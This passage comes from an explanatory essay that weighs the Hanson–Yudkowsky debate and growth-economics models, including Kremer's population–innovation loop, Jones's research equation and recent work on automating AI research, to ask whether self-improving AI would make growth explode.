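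Yudkowsky objected that the forecast ignores what the next innovation is. He could believe that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would lead the economy to double every seven years or so, but he saw no reason to predict a one-month doubling time both for those drugs and for a machine that redesigned itself. Hanson replied that he was averaging over whatever might come next and did not think every innovation would have the same effect. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but such an average is of limited use to someone who already knows that the next innovation will be a better mind.

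### Testing ideas on familiar cases

Hanson (2008), in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, tested the idea of self-improvement against a known case. Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he then led a team that did so for years. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. If tools that improve tools could give a small group a runaway lead, this group should have had one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks that even a visit to the future to see modern software would have made little difference, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

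Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison. Engelbart's team improved its tools, but its members had the same brains in 1970 as in 1962. According to the fixed-brain argument, the example shows that reinvesting in tools can disappoint, but not what happens when people reinvest in minds.

Hanson thinks a new set of concepts should work on cases we understand before anyone relies on it for a case we do not. He calls such concepts abstractions, because each leaves out some details to bring out others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, one needs its length and the weight of its head but not its colour. Economists have spent decades applying their abstractions to innovation and growth, and Hanson thinks a mind that improves itself is a similar system, in which knowledge feeds back into growth. By contrast, Yudkowsky had developed his own ideas about optimisation, which few others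 had used.

Yudkowsky answered that the hammer example supports him, because we judge the hammer by its own properties rather than by grouping it with other objects and assuming it will behave as they did. Similarly, he argued, one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because one knows what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second kind of reasoning can work even if nobody has drunk hemlock before. He also thought that anyone who uses the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has almost assumed the conclusion.

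*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* offers some evidence about which habit of mind works better. ("FOOM" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in one AI's abilities.) It scores incidental predictions that the two men made between 2008 and 2013, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, and calls his reliance on proven abstractions a good policy. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, developers to share improvements easily, and computing power to matter more than a few brilliant ideas. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was a dead end, and that AI would come before copied human brains. None of these predictions tests Hanson's growth forecast itself, and he was wrong about copied brains, the technology he expected to cause the next jump in growth.

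### A test on the growth record

In June 2008 Hanson applied his rule to Yudkowsky's account of history, in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. Yudkowsky had written that a few innovations, such as sex and science, changed the process that produces innovations, after which "everything proceeds faster". Hanson read this as a ranking of causes, with new optimisation processes (natural selection, human brains with culture, and perhaps AI) at the top. Improvements to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, come next. Ordinary inventions, which do not change the process, come last.

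If the ranking is right, the growth record should show an enormous speed-up when humans arrived and much smaller ones later. Hanson found instead that humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor. He also looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them improved natural selection, and none was a new optimisation process. He admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a strict test.

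Hanson also thinks the proposed causes are wrong. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. He finds it more likely that people slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. For industry, he again points to networks of specialists, which could form only in a large and dense enough economy. On this view, changes to how people think were neither necessary nor sufficient for the largest speed-ups. A machine might likewise become able to rewrite itself without being able to do it well.

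The most important comparison in Hanson's series is also the least reliable. He measures the difference humans made by comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of a human population, and the population figure rests on disputed estimates for foragers. If the forager population doubled every 7,300 years, the arrival of humans sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's theory. This does not confirm the theory, because the comparison is still between brain growth and population growth, but Hanson's test cannot refute it either.

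### Yudkowsky's answer, and what it costs

Yudkowsky had not considered farming when he wrote about major innovations. He later concluded that it mattered to optimisation mainly because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, some of whom could eventually specialise and invent writing. Farming added thinking in one of the four ways, by increasing the number of minds, though these were possibly slightly worse because early farmers ate badly.

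Yudkowsky also doubted that growth measures the right thing. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better will replace the old kind, but the same territory may then support fewer wolves, even though evolution has found a better design. Better weapons could reduce human numbers in the same way. He would rather measure how quickly good new designs replace old ones, though neither fossils nor output figures show this directly.

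His main reply is in *Life's Story Continues* (November 2008). He divides the speed of progress into three parts:

- how many good designs lie close to the present one, and how good they are;
- how many resources go into the search, such as the size of a breeding population;
- how efficiently the process turns those resources into search.

The process itself rarely changes, so most of the record consists of one discovery opening the way to others. Many-celled animals, for example, made a huge range of new bodies possible without changing how natural selection works. Progress can even accelerate with no change to the process, if each discovery brings better ones within reach. Yudkowsky claims that all this happened with almost no feedback to the optimiser, and that adding the feedback should make progress much faster.

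He also explains why changes that speed up evolution are rare. Natural selection cannot favour a change for speeding up evolution a thousand generations later. The change must benefit its carriers almost at once or it will die out. Engineers can plan further ahead, so the rarity of such changes in nature does not show that they are hard to make or have little effect.

This answer protects the theory from Hanson's test, but growth history can then hardly count against it. If a great speed-up follows an ordinary invention, the explanation has to be that the invention opened up a rich area of the search. If no visible speed-up follows a change to the process, good designs may have been scarce, or the benefits may have gone into something other than numbers. With three adjustable parts and no independent measurements of them, the theory can fit almost any growth curve. Hanson asked why, if past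 speed-ups had no particular connection with changes to the optimiser, we should expect a future change of that kind to cause one.

Yudkowsky proposes tests outside the growth record. He roughly estimates that evolution should speed up with the logarithm of population size until the population is large enough to try every nearby mutation. If so, growing a population from 1,000 organisms to a million would only double the pace, which biologists could check in a laboratory. He also expects sex to make good adaptations spread faster. These predictions concern natural selection, so confirming them would reveal little about how much more a better human or machine mind would discover.

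Yudkowsky said he asked only easy questions of his theory, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the age of animals. It is much harder to say whether the returns to self-improvement fall in the narrow range that would allow a gradual takeoff, but he classed that question as easy too. In the example of researchers who run on their own chips, modest changes in how fast the work gets harder made the difference between an explosion and a slowdown, and a qualitative account of evolution does not give that rate.

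Hanson conceded that innovations which change the optimiser may well be larger than average, but maintained that many other things also determine an innovation's size. By this point both men accepted that history contains few clear cases of improvement to the optimiser. The lack of cases weakens Hanson's refutation and means that Yudkowsky's forecast depends on his causal argument.

### Fast growth from copied minds

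Hanson's preferred cause for the next jump is the copying of human brains onto computers, which does not involve better minds. He arrived at it by asking which innovation could be large enough. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small percentage of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them would barely change overall growth. Wages, by contrast, make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything.

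In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gives three reasons why such an economy would grow so fast. A factory can build a machine worker much sooner than parents and schools can raise a human one, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so workers made of computers would keep getting cheaper. And a faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, which would make computers improve faster.

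Hanson compares human tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. So far, machines have taken over one task at a time, often raising the value of the tasks still left to humans, as when mass-produced cars increased the demand for car designers. Copied brains would have roughly human abilities at almost everything, so a small drop in their cost could let them take over many jobs at once, like water flooding a plateau. He therefore expects an abrupt change after two centuries of gradual automation.

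In Hanson's 1998 formal model of a machine-intelligence economy, world output without machine intelligence grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. With machine intelligence, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth is then ten times as fast, but the doubling time is still far longer than the two weeks he gets from past transitions. He notes that such models can give much shorter doubling times under other assumptions. But the mechanism gives no particular reason to expect a speed-up of 150 or 250 times, so anyone who trusts it more than the past pattern should expect a wide range of possible speed-ups.

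Copying can produce growth even when better minds bring no return, so if the world economy started to double every month, that would not show that better minds had caused it.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "more of the same but faster" and thought it left out what the copies would do next. Hanson had assumed that firms would soon find ways to run a copied brain on a small fraction of the original computing power. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who understood the brain well enough to run it on a thousandth of the computing power, without driving it mad, could also make it smarter.

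Carl Shulman, who took part in the discussion, made a similar point about speed and numbers. He described a researcher who does a hundred years' worth of thinking about AI in eight hours, then splits into a million copies that each run a thousand times as fast as a human. He asked whether Hanson really believed that the copies could not design a superhuman AI within a month.

Hanson expected his economy of copies to try reorganising minds, but he thought the copies would soon take the easy gains and find the rest very hard, as he had found AI problems to be when he worked on them. Neither his growth curves nor the copying model provides evidence for this claim about diminishing returns to better minds. The more modest case for leaving the quality of minds out is that economists have some experience with the effects of adding workers, and almost none with the effects of redesigning them.

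### Which past events are similar?

Taking the outside view requires deciding which past cases resemble the new one. In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson chose animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He warned that people who prefer to reason from details would find excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, as investors had done when they thought the old rules did not apply to internet companies. He recommended being open-minded but wary.

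Yudkowsky took this as an attempt to end the argument by making further reasoning look like a vice. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he says that if he had to choose a reference class, it would contain the change from lifeless matter to life and the change from evolved designs to human ones. He would conclude from it that forecasters who expect things to continue much as before are far too cautious. But he would rather not choose. If one AI rapidly outgrew everything else, the comparison to the origin of life would seem obvious afterwards, and if the whole economy sped up together, the comparison to farming would.

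In the discussion that followed, Hanson objected that he had spent years engaging with the details and had never treated one projection as the last word. He does not see a sharp line between the two views. He cares about how well others have tested the concepts a forecaster uses, and how many inferences connect those concepts to the forecast. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson does not usually try to shut down debate. He suggested listing the past events without labels such as "singularity" and asking how much they imply about a self-improving machine. He thought that farming, described plainly, would imply very little.

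One participant defended simple forecasting methods by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting foreign affairs. This supports Hanson's distrust of elaborate stories, but forecasters can check such models against many outcomes, while Hanson has only two economic transitions, or three if he counts one in which the quantity being measured changes from brains to people. Yudkowsky's reference class is an even worse basis for a numerical forecast, because it has two members and no growth rates.

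Hanson's class has the advantage that others can check its criterion, a lasting jump in a measured growth rate. But he doesn't apply the criterion consistently, because he has to change what he measures to include anything before the foraging era. The criterion also assumes that growth came in steps. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* leaves open the possibility that growth accelerated continuously, in which case there are no separate jumps to compare.

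Hanson was still relying on past cases when he discussed AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that the excitement about AI resembled earlier booms. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much too long given the progress since then. But he said his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, and in particular signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

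## History as a measure of what more researchers achieve

Yudkowsky argues that because human brains have stayed constant, past growth cannot show what better minds would achieve. An economist can use the same constancy to study what more minds achieve. If the quality of individual minds never changed, it cannot have made growth speed up, and history comes closer to an experiment in which only the number of minds varied. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology hardly advanced for tens of thousands of years after modern brains appeared, even on the disputed view that they are only 40,000 years old. Something other than biology has to explain the later acceleration, and the growing number of people is an obvious candidate.

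This matters for AI because a million copies of a program that does research as well as a person would be like a million extra researchers. Forecasting their effect requires the two exponents in Jones's equation, λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. We might be able to estimate both from past growth without knowing what a better mind would do.

### More people, more ideas, more food

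The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the best-known version of this reading. His model starts with farmers working a fixed amount of land:

output = A · L^(1−s)

A is the level of technology, L is the population, and s is the share of output that goes to landowners. L includes everyone because anyone might invent something. Each additional person adds less output than the last because the amount of land is fixed. In the Malthusian condition, where income per head is at subsistence, L is proportional to A^(1/s). Kremer considers a third a generous figure for s. If s is a third, doubling A eventually supports eight times as many people, because the additional people also raise output.

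Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast:

growth rate of technology = δ · L

This is Jones's equation with λ at 1 and β at 0, which means no duplicated effort and no exhaustion of easy ideas. Since technology limits population, the two growth rates move together, and

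growth rate of population = (δ/s) · L

Each doubling of the population therefore takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so the population would become infinite after 2,000 years. In 1960 the electrical engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. When that day passed, the world population was a little over eight billion.

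In Kremer's fuller model, population lags behind technology, so incomes slowly rise until birth rates fall and population growth slows. After that, more ideas no longer lead to more people, although more people may still lead to more ideas.

### The test on population data

If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the size of the population would be unrelated to its later growth rate. Kremer tested this with 37 estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1980. For every extra billion people, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The result was nearly the same when he used only the data after 200 BCE, and three other published population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

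Random errors in the data would tend to hide this pattern. If a historian underestimates the population in one century, growth into the next century looks too fast, so low population appears to go with high growth. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled Kremer's main source, also did not share his theory. They expected population to jump after a great invention and then level off.

Brains were not constant over the whole of Kremer's data, which begin with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species with a smaller brain. He included it because it made tools and so should follow the same law. He found signs that growth before 200 BCE was somewhat higher than the later pattern implied, and he named biological evolution and the settlement of empty land as possible reasons. But only two of the 37 estimates predate *Homo sapiens*, and the slope remains when they are left out.

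Kremer's own table includes a harder case for the model. Between 1000 BCE and the year 1, world population rose from 50 million to 170 million, or by about 0.12 percent a year. Over the next thousand years it rose only to 265 million, or by 0.04 percent a year. The second period began with more than three times as many potential inventors as the first, yet its growth rate was almost two thirds lower. Kremer attributes lapses like this to shocks, such as the decline of Rome and later the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which should average out over long periods. That is reasonable, but if a shock can last a millennium, the time before industry contains few independent periods to average over.

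Even a perfect fit would not give λ and β separately. When Kremer allows for both, the growth rate of population becomes proportional to

L^(λ − sβ)

so the data reveal only the combination λ − sβ. His estimates of it range from 0.9 to 1.4, and he advises taking them with a grain of salt. If λ cannot exceed 1, even an exponent of 1 leaves no room for duplicated effort or for ideas getting harder to find. One explanation is that larger populations made each inventor more productive, since people in cities meet more often and can specialise. In that case the historical exponent includes the benefits of living close together and trading, which copies of a program may or may not share.

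### Regions that lost contact

The best evidence for the model comes from comparing isolated regions, and does not depend on the timing of world growth. Around 10,000 BCE the ice sheets melted, and rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology by 1500, when regular contact resumed.

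Kremer assumed that every region began with the same population density, about 0.03 people per square kilometre, and set the productivity of inventors so that his model matched the Old World's density in 1500. The model then predicts the densities of the other three regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Estimated people per km² in 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
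| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, the people of mainland Australia hunted and gathered, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If size made no difference, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 24.

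Comparing regions has an advantage over using the world series. A change that affected people everywhere, such as a warmer climate or a gradual change in brains, could have accelerated world growth even if population played no part, but it could not explain why one region outpaced another. However, regions differ in more than size. They also had different plants and animals available to domesticate, for example, and four cases are too few to separate these causes. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas. It fits the Old World only if inventors there were about six times as productive as those in the world series, although Kremer thinks some of the gap comes from underestimates of the early population and from ideas spreading between regions.

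The basic model also does not allow people to lose technology. The Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. The people of nearby Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman's 2020 curve follows the same tradition but uses world output instead of population. His model includes random shocks to growth in every period, so it gives a range of possible futures. On the median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the historical process is unstable, not as a literal prediction.

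Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, disputed this use of history the same year in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that most population figures for the farming era are too speculative to test a law that relates growth to size. He also thought the record might show one great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, with causes of its own, rather than a feedback loop that had run smoothly since farming began.

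Comparing more data sets does not settle the matter, because they overlap. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces the sources of the long series. DeLong, Hanson's main source, combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's income estimates, and Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. So Hanson's separate growth modes and Kremer's smooth acceleration were fitted to largely the same early population estimates.

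The choice of curve affects what we can learn from history about the effect of extra researchers. If the Industrial Revolution was a normal step in Kremer's loop, the speed-up around 1800 is evidence about the effect of having more people. If new institutions raised δ by making each inventor more productive, crediting the speed-up to population growth would exaggerate the effect of having more people. Kremer's tests show a break in 1800 when he ends the data in 1960, and he finds a rise in research productivity plausible.

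### When copies of an AI speed up research

Ideas no longer raise the human population much, but they can still raise the number of artificial researchers. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth replaces the old loop, in which people produce ideas and ideas increase the population, with one between ideas and AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it further.

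Ord derives the condition for acceleration from Jones's equation. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour the developers get from each unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing they devote to research. Then

L = C · A

Substituting C · A for L gives

rate of progress = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) if C is fixed. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers' contribution must outweigh both their duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of the problems.

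Suppose λ is 0.75. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If β is 1, it multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. If the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes six months when β is 0.5 and two years when β is 1.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10 months | 14 months |
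| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 57 months |

With β at 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that their total time approaches 75 months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Efficiency presumably has a ceiling, but such a model can still be useful if it describes growth over several orders of magnitude. Acceleration also doesn't have to make efficiency infinite on a fixed date. If progress were proportional to A · log(A), for example, growth would accelerate forever, but efficiency would always be finite.

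The AI loop must meet a stricter condition to accelerate than Kremer's loop for ancient populations. Kremer's loop accelerates if λ exceeds sβ, while the AI loop accelerates only if λ exceeds β. This is because a doubling of farming technology could eventually feed eight times as many people when s was a third, whereas a doubling of software efficiency only doubles the number of copies. If λ is 0.75 and β is 1, each doubling of technology would have multiplied its growth rate by about 2.4 in Kremer's world, but would slow AI progress. A means something different in each model, so we should not expect β to be the same in both. Still, even if Kremer is right about everything, past acceleration does not show that the AI loop would accelerate.

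### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the main source of estimates of β for modern research. The economists treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They find that the number has risen across industries, products and firms, while productivity has fallen sharply. Keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

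The philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this pattern in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

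Thorstad considers whether artificial researchers could escape the trend. He grants that they would cope better with one of its causes, the growing body of knowledge that a human must master before adding to it. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves and would affect any researcher. He adds that even a slow decline adds up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

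The decline is real, but the conclusion does not follow, because the number of researchers also compounds. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, ten doublings of efficiency make the next percentage gain 32 times as hard. They also multiply the number of researchers by 1,024, which increases effective research effort about 181-fold after allowing for duplication. Progress is then between five and six times as fast, though each researcher achieves far less than at the start. Human research already works partly in this way. In their working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) attribute exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity.

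Moore's law, Thorstad's main example, is in fact rather favourable to acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of researchers was therefore enough to sustain about five doublings of chip capacity, which puts β at about a fifth of λ. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers doubled whenever chip capacity did, their numbers would have grown about three-million-fold, when 18-fold growth was enough to hold the pace steady.

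This calculation holds only while the ratio stays the same. Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end or think it already has. In the pond analogy, having few fish left corresponds to a β that rises over time, which Jones's equation cannot represent because its exponents are fixed. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against extending the curve over many orders of magnitude, as the singularity hypothesis requires, than against expecting any acceleration at all.

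Fields also differ widely. For the US economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use values from Bloom and colleagues that amount to a λ of 1 and a β of 3. If AI software were like that, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate to a quarter. A forecaster needs β for the technology that multiplies the researchers, and the histories of chips and the whole economy don't supply it for software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone and about 80 percent for increases in chip production alone.

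### Several loops at once

Better software helps engineers design better chips, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that help one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

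A small change to Ord's equation shows why. Suppose every doubling of software efficiency also brings in enough money and better hardware to raise computing power by about 41 percent, so that C grows as A^0.5. The number of researchers then grows as A^1.5. With λ at 0.75 and β at 1, the values at which progress slowed before the change, each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 1.09.

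Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI and assumed that AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result is better evidence of how easily the loops cross the threshold than of what the world will look like in six years. It also depends on the starting assumption that software research is fully automated. The researchers report that tasks AI cannot yet do will not prevent the explosion if those tasks are automated fast enough.

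### Tasks that stay slow

Jones and Tonetti agree that automation speeds up growth, but find that the acceleration may be very slow. In their model, production consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. For example, a restaurant with an infinite supply of cooked food still needs someone to carry the plates. They call the slow tasks weak links. They measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which they set to 0.3. A value of 0 would mean that one task can never make up for another.

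If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of the economy's costs, and everything else stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1−x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. If AI instead did all the work that people can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3 and would more than triple with σ at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists find hard to measure, especially for kinds of automation that nobody has seen yet.

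These are one-off gains with a fixed set of tasks. Growth over decades comes from moving more tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines got better at their tasks each year by 3.6 percentage points more than people did at theirs. Here the constant human brain appears as the weak link itself: Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year, and that rate holds back the whole economy until machines take over the last human tasks. (To find out which tasks businesses had automated, they asked ChatGPT, and describe this step as heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of what it reported, most of the gap between machines and people disappears.)

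They then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been at the old rate of growth. For about 75 years, the economy follows almost the same path whether machines eventually do every task or always leave 3 percent to people. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

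Both calibrations treat AI as a continuation of some past automation. The commentary *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to this. It cites 13 percent growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario and expects at least 30 percent, because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti suppose. Jones and Tonetti's disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is also about how fast automation will happen. In both models, a few slow tasks can hold everything back, but growth explodes once machines take over enough of them quickly enough. The growth record shows how fast people automated tasks with tractors, assembly lines and ordinary software, but not how fast they will do so with machines that can learn most jobs.

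### How many ordinary researchers equal a better one?

Every model in this family adds up researchers as interchangeable units. An AI that works half as well as a person counts as half a researcher, so two copies of it count as one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that real research does not work like this. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, the predecessors of ChatGPT. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates which tasks an AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them.

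In Jones's equation with the quality term q^γ added earlier, one mind of quality q contributes as much as q^(γ/λ) minds of quality 1. With λ at 0.75, a mind twice as good as a human one would contribute as much as 1.1 ordinary researchers if γ is 0.1, and about 100 if γ is 5. Data on Kremer's populations, the engineers behind Moore's law and a century of automation can help to estimate λ and β, but not γ. If some discoveries are beyond any number of ordinary researchers, there is no such equivalence, and even a perfect estimate of what more minds achieve would set no upper limit on what better minds could do.

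## The view that the intelligence behind growth was collective and did change

Yudkowsky and the growth economists disagree about a great deal, but both treat the individual brain as the unit of intelligence and ask what more brains, or better ones, would discover. Some critics think the intelligence behind growth belongs to societies instead. Building a chip factory takes a whole society, with its language, writing, schools, science, markets and computers, and people have rebuilt that system many times. If the system does the inventing, then intelligence has been improving itself for thousands of years, and the history of growth shows the results.

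### Two meanings of intelligence

The writer Magnus Vinding distinguishes intelligence as an individual's cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure, from intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive ability helps with most goals, but so do tools such as cranes and rockets, and some goals, such as reaching the Moon, can't be achieved without tools. On the usual view, individual cognitive ability has changed little in 20,000 years, while humanity's ability to achieve goals has grown enormously.

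The distinction matters for forecasts. Someone who thinks individual ability is the main limit on progress will expect an explosion once machines have much more of it. Vinding thinks progress also depends on many other things, such as mines, power stations, instruments and factories, so removing the limit on ability would help only until one of these became the next limit.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers built with Intel chips to design better chips. Naam calls such a company a self-improving superintelligence, since its people and machines together can do what no individual can. But Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.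 On this view, whether intelligence can grow explosively depends on whether the whole economy can.

Naam measures growth by Google's revenue, staff and servers, which are poor measures for this purpose because a company can run out of customers while its products keep improving. Chip capacity doubled every two years for decades.

Vinding also points out that world economic growth slowed from over 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Over the same period, computers already far outdid people at arithmetic and data storage, and they overtook people at more tasks every decade. He argues that growth should have been rising if human cognitive ability were the main limit. He considers this only weak evidence. It is weak because Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links produces the same pattern as long as some essential tasks still need people.

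### Chollet's case that civilisation already improves itself

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion misunderstand both intelligence and self-improving systems.

He argues that a brain can do little apart from its body, upbringing and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not by itself increase output. No individual has designed a mind better than their own. If anyone builds a superhuman AI, it will be the work of billions of people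 over thousands of years, and it will be one more contributor to the civilisation that made it.

Chollet concludes that the loop of self-improvement has been running for a long time and has produced only linear progress. He says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly, which offsets the gains.

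Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs decades of it. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. After three days it played far better than any human, although people had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations.

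This refutes the general claim that a single system can never outdo what a civilisation has achieved on a problem. It is weaker evidence about science. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from a vast number of games played entirely on a computer, whereas a chemist has to wait for physical reactions to happen.

Chollet also claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast and still had computers, but could run no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast, rather than a thousand, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. Nobody has measured either number, but Chollet's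 claim requires the speedup from faster thinking to be close to one, which is hard to believe.

Yudkowsky and Chollet are partly talking about different things when they discuss the pace of progress. Yudkowsky points out that world output has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems do not grow that way. But he broadly agrees that recent science has advanced linearly. He blames bureaucracy, and expects a single unified mind to avoid the problem. He gives no evidence for this, and the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured could equally come from harder problems.

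### How culture could set humans apart

In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson says that humans beat other primates "mainly via culture sharing". He thinks this advantage at first let humans innovate faster but did not immediately make them perform better.

In his AI Impacts interview, Hanson said that a person who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. To learn a skill from another person, someone has to watch closely, match the movements to their own body and control their hands well enough to repeat them. Chimpanzees are somewhat worse at each of these. Hanson thinks human ancestors improved modestly until they crossed a threshold, after which their inventions could accumulate. On this view, a small change in brains could have had an enormous effect without any new design.

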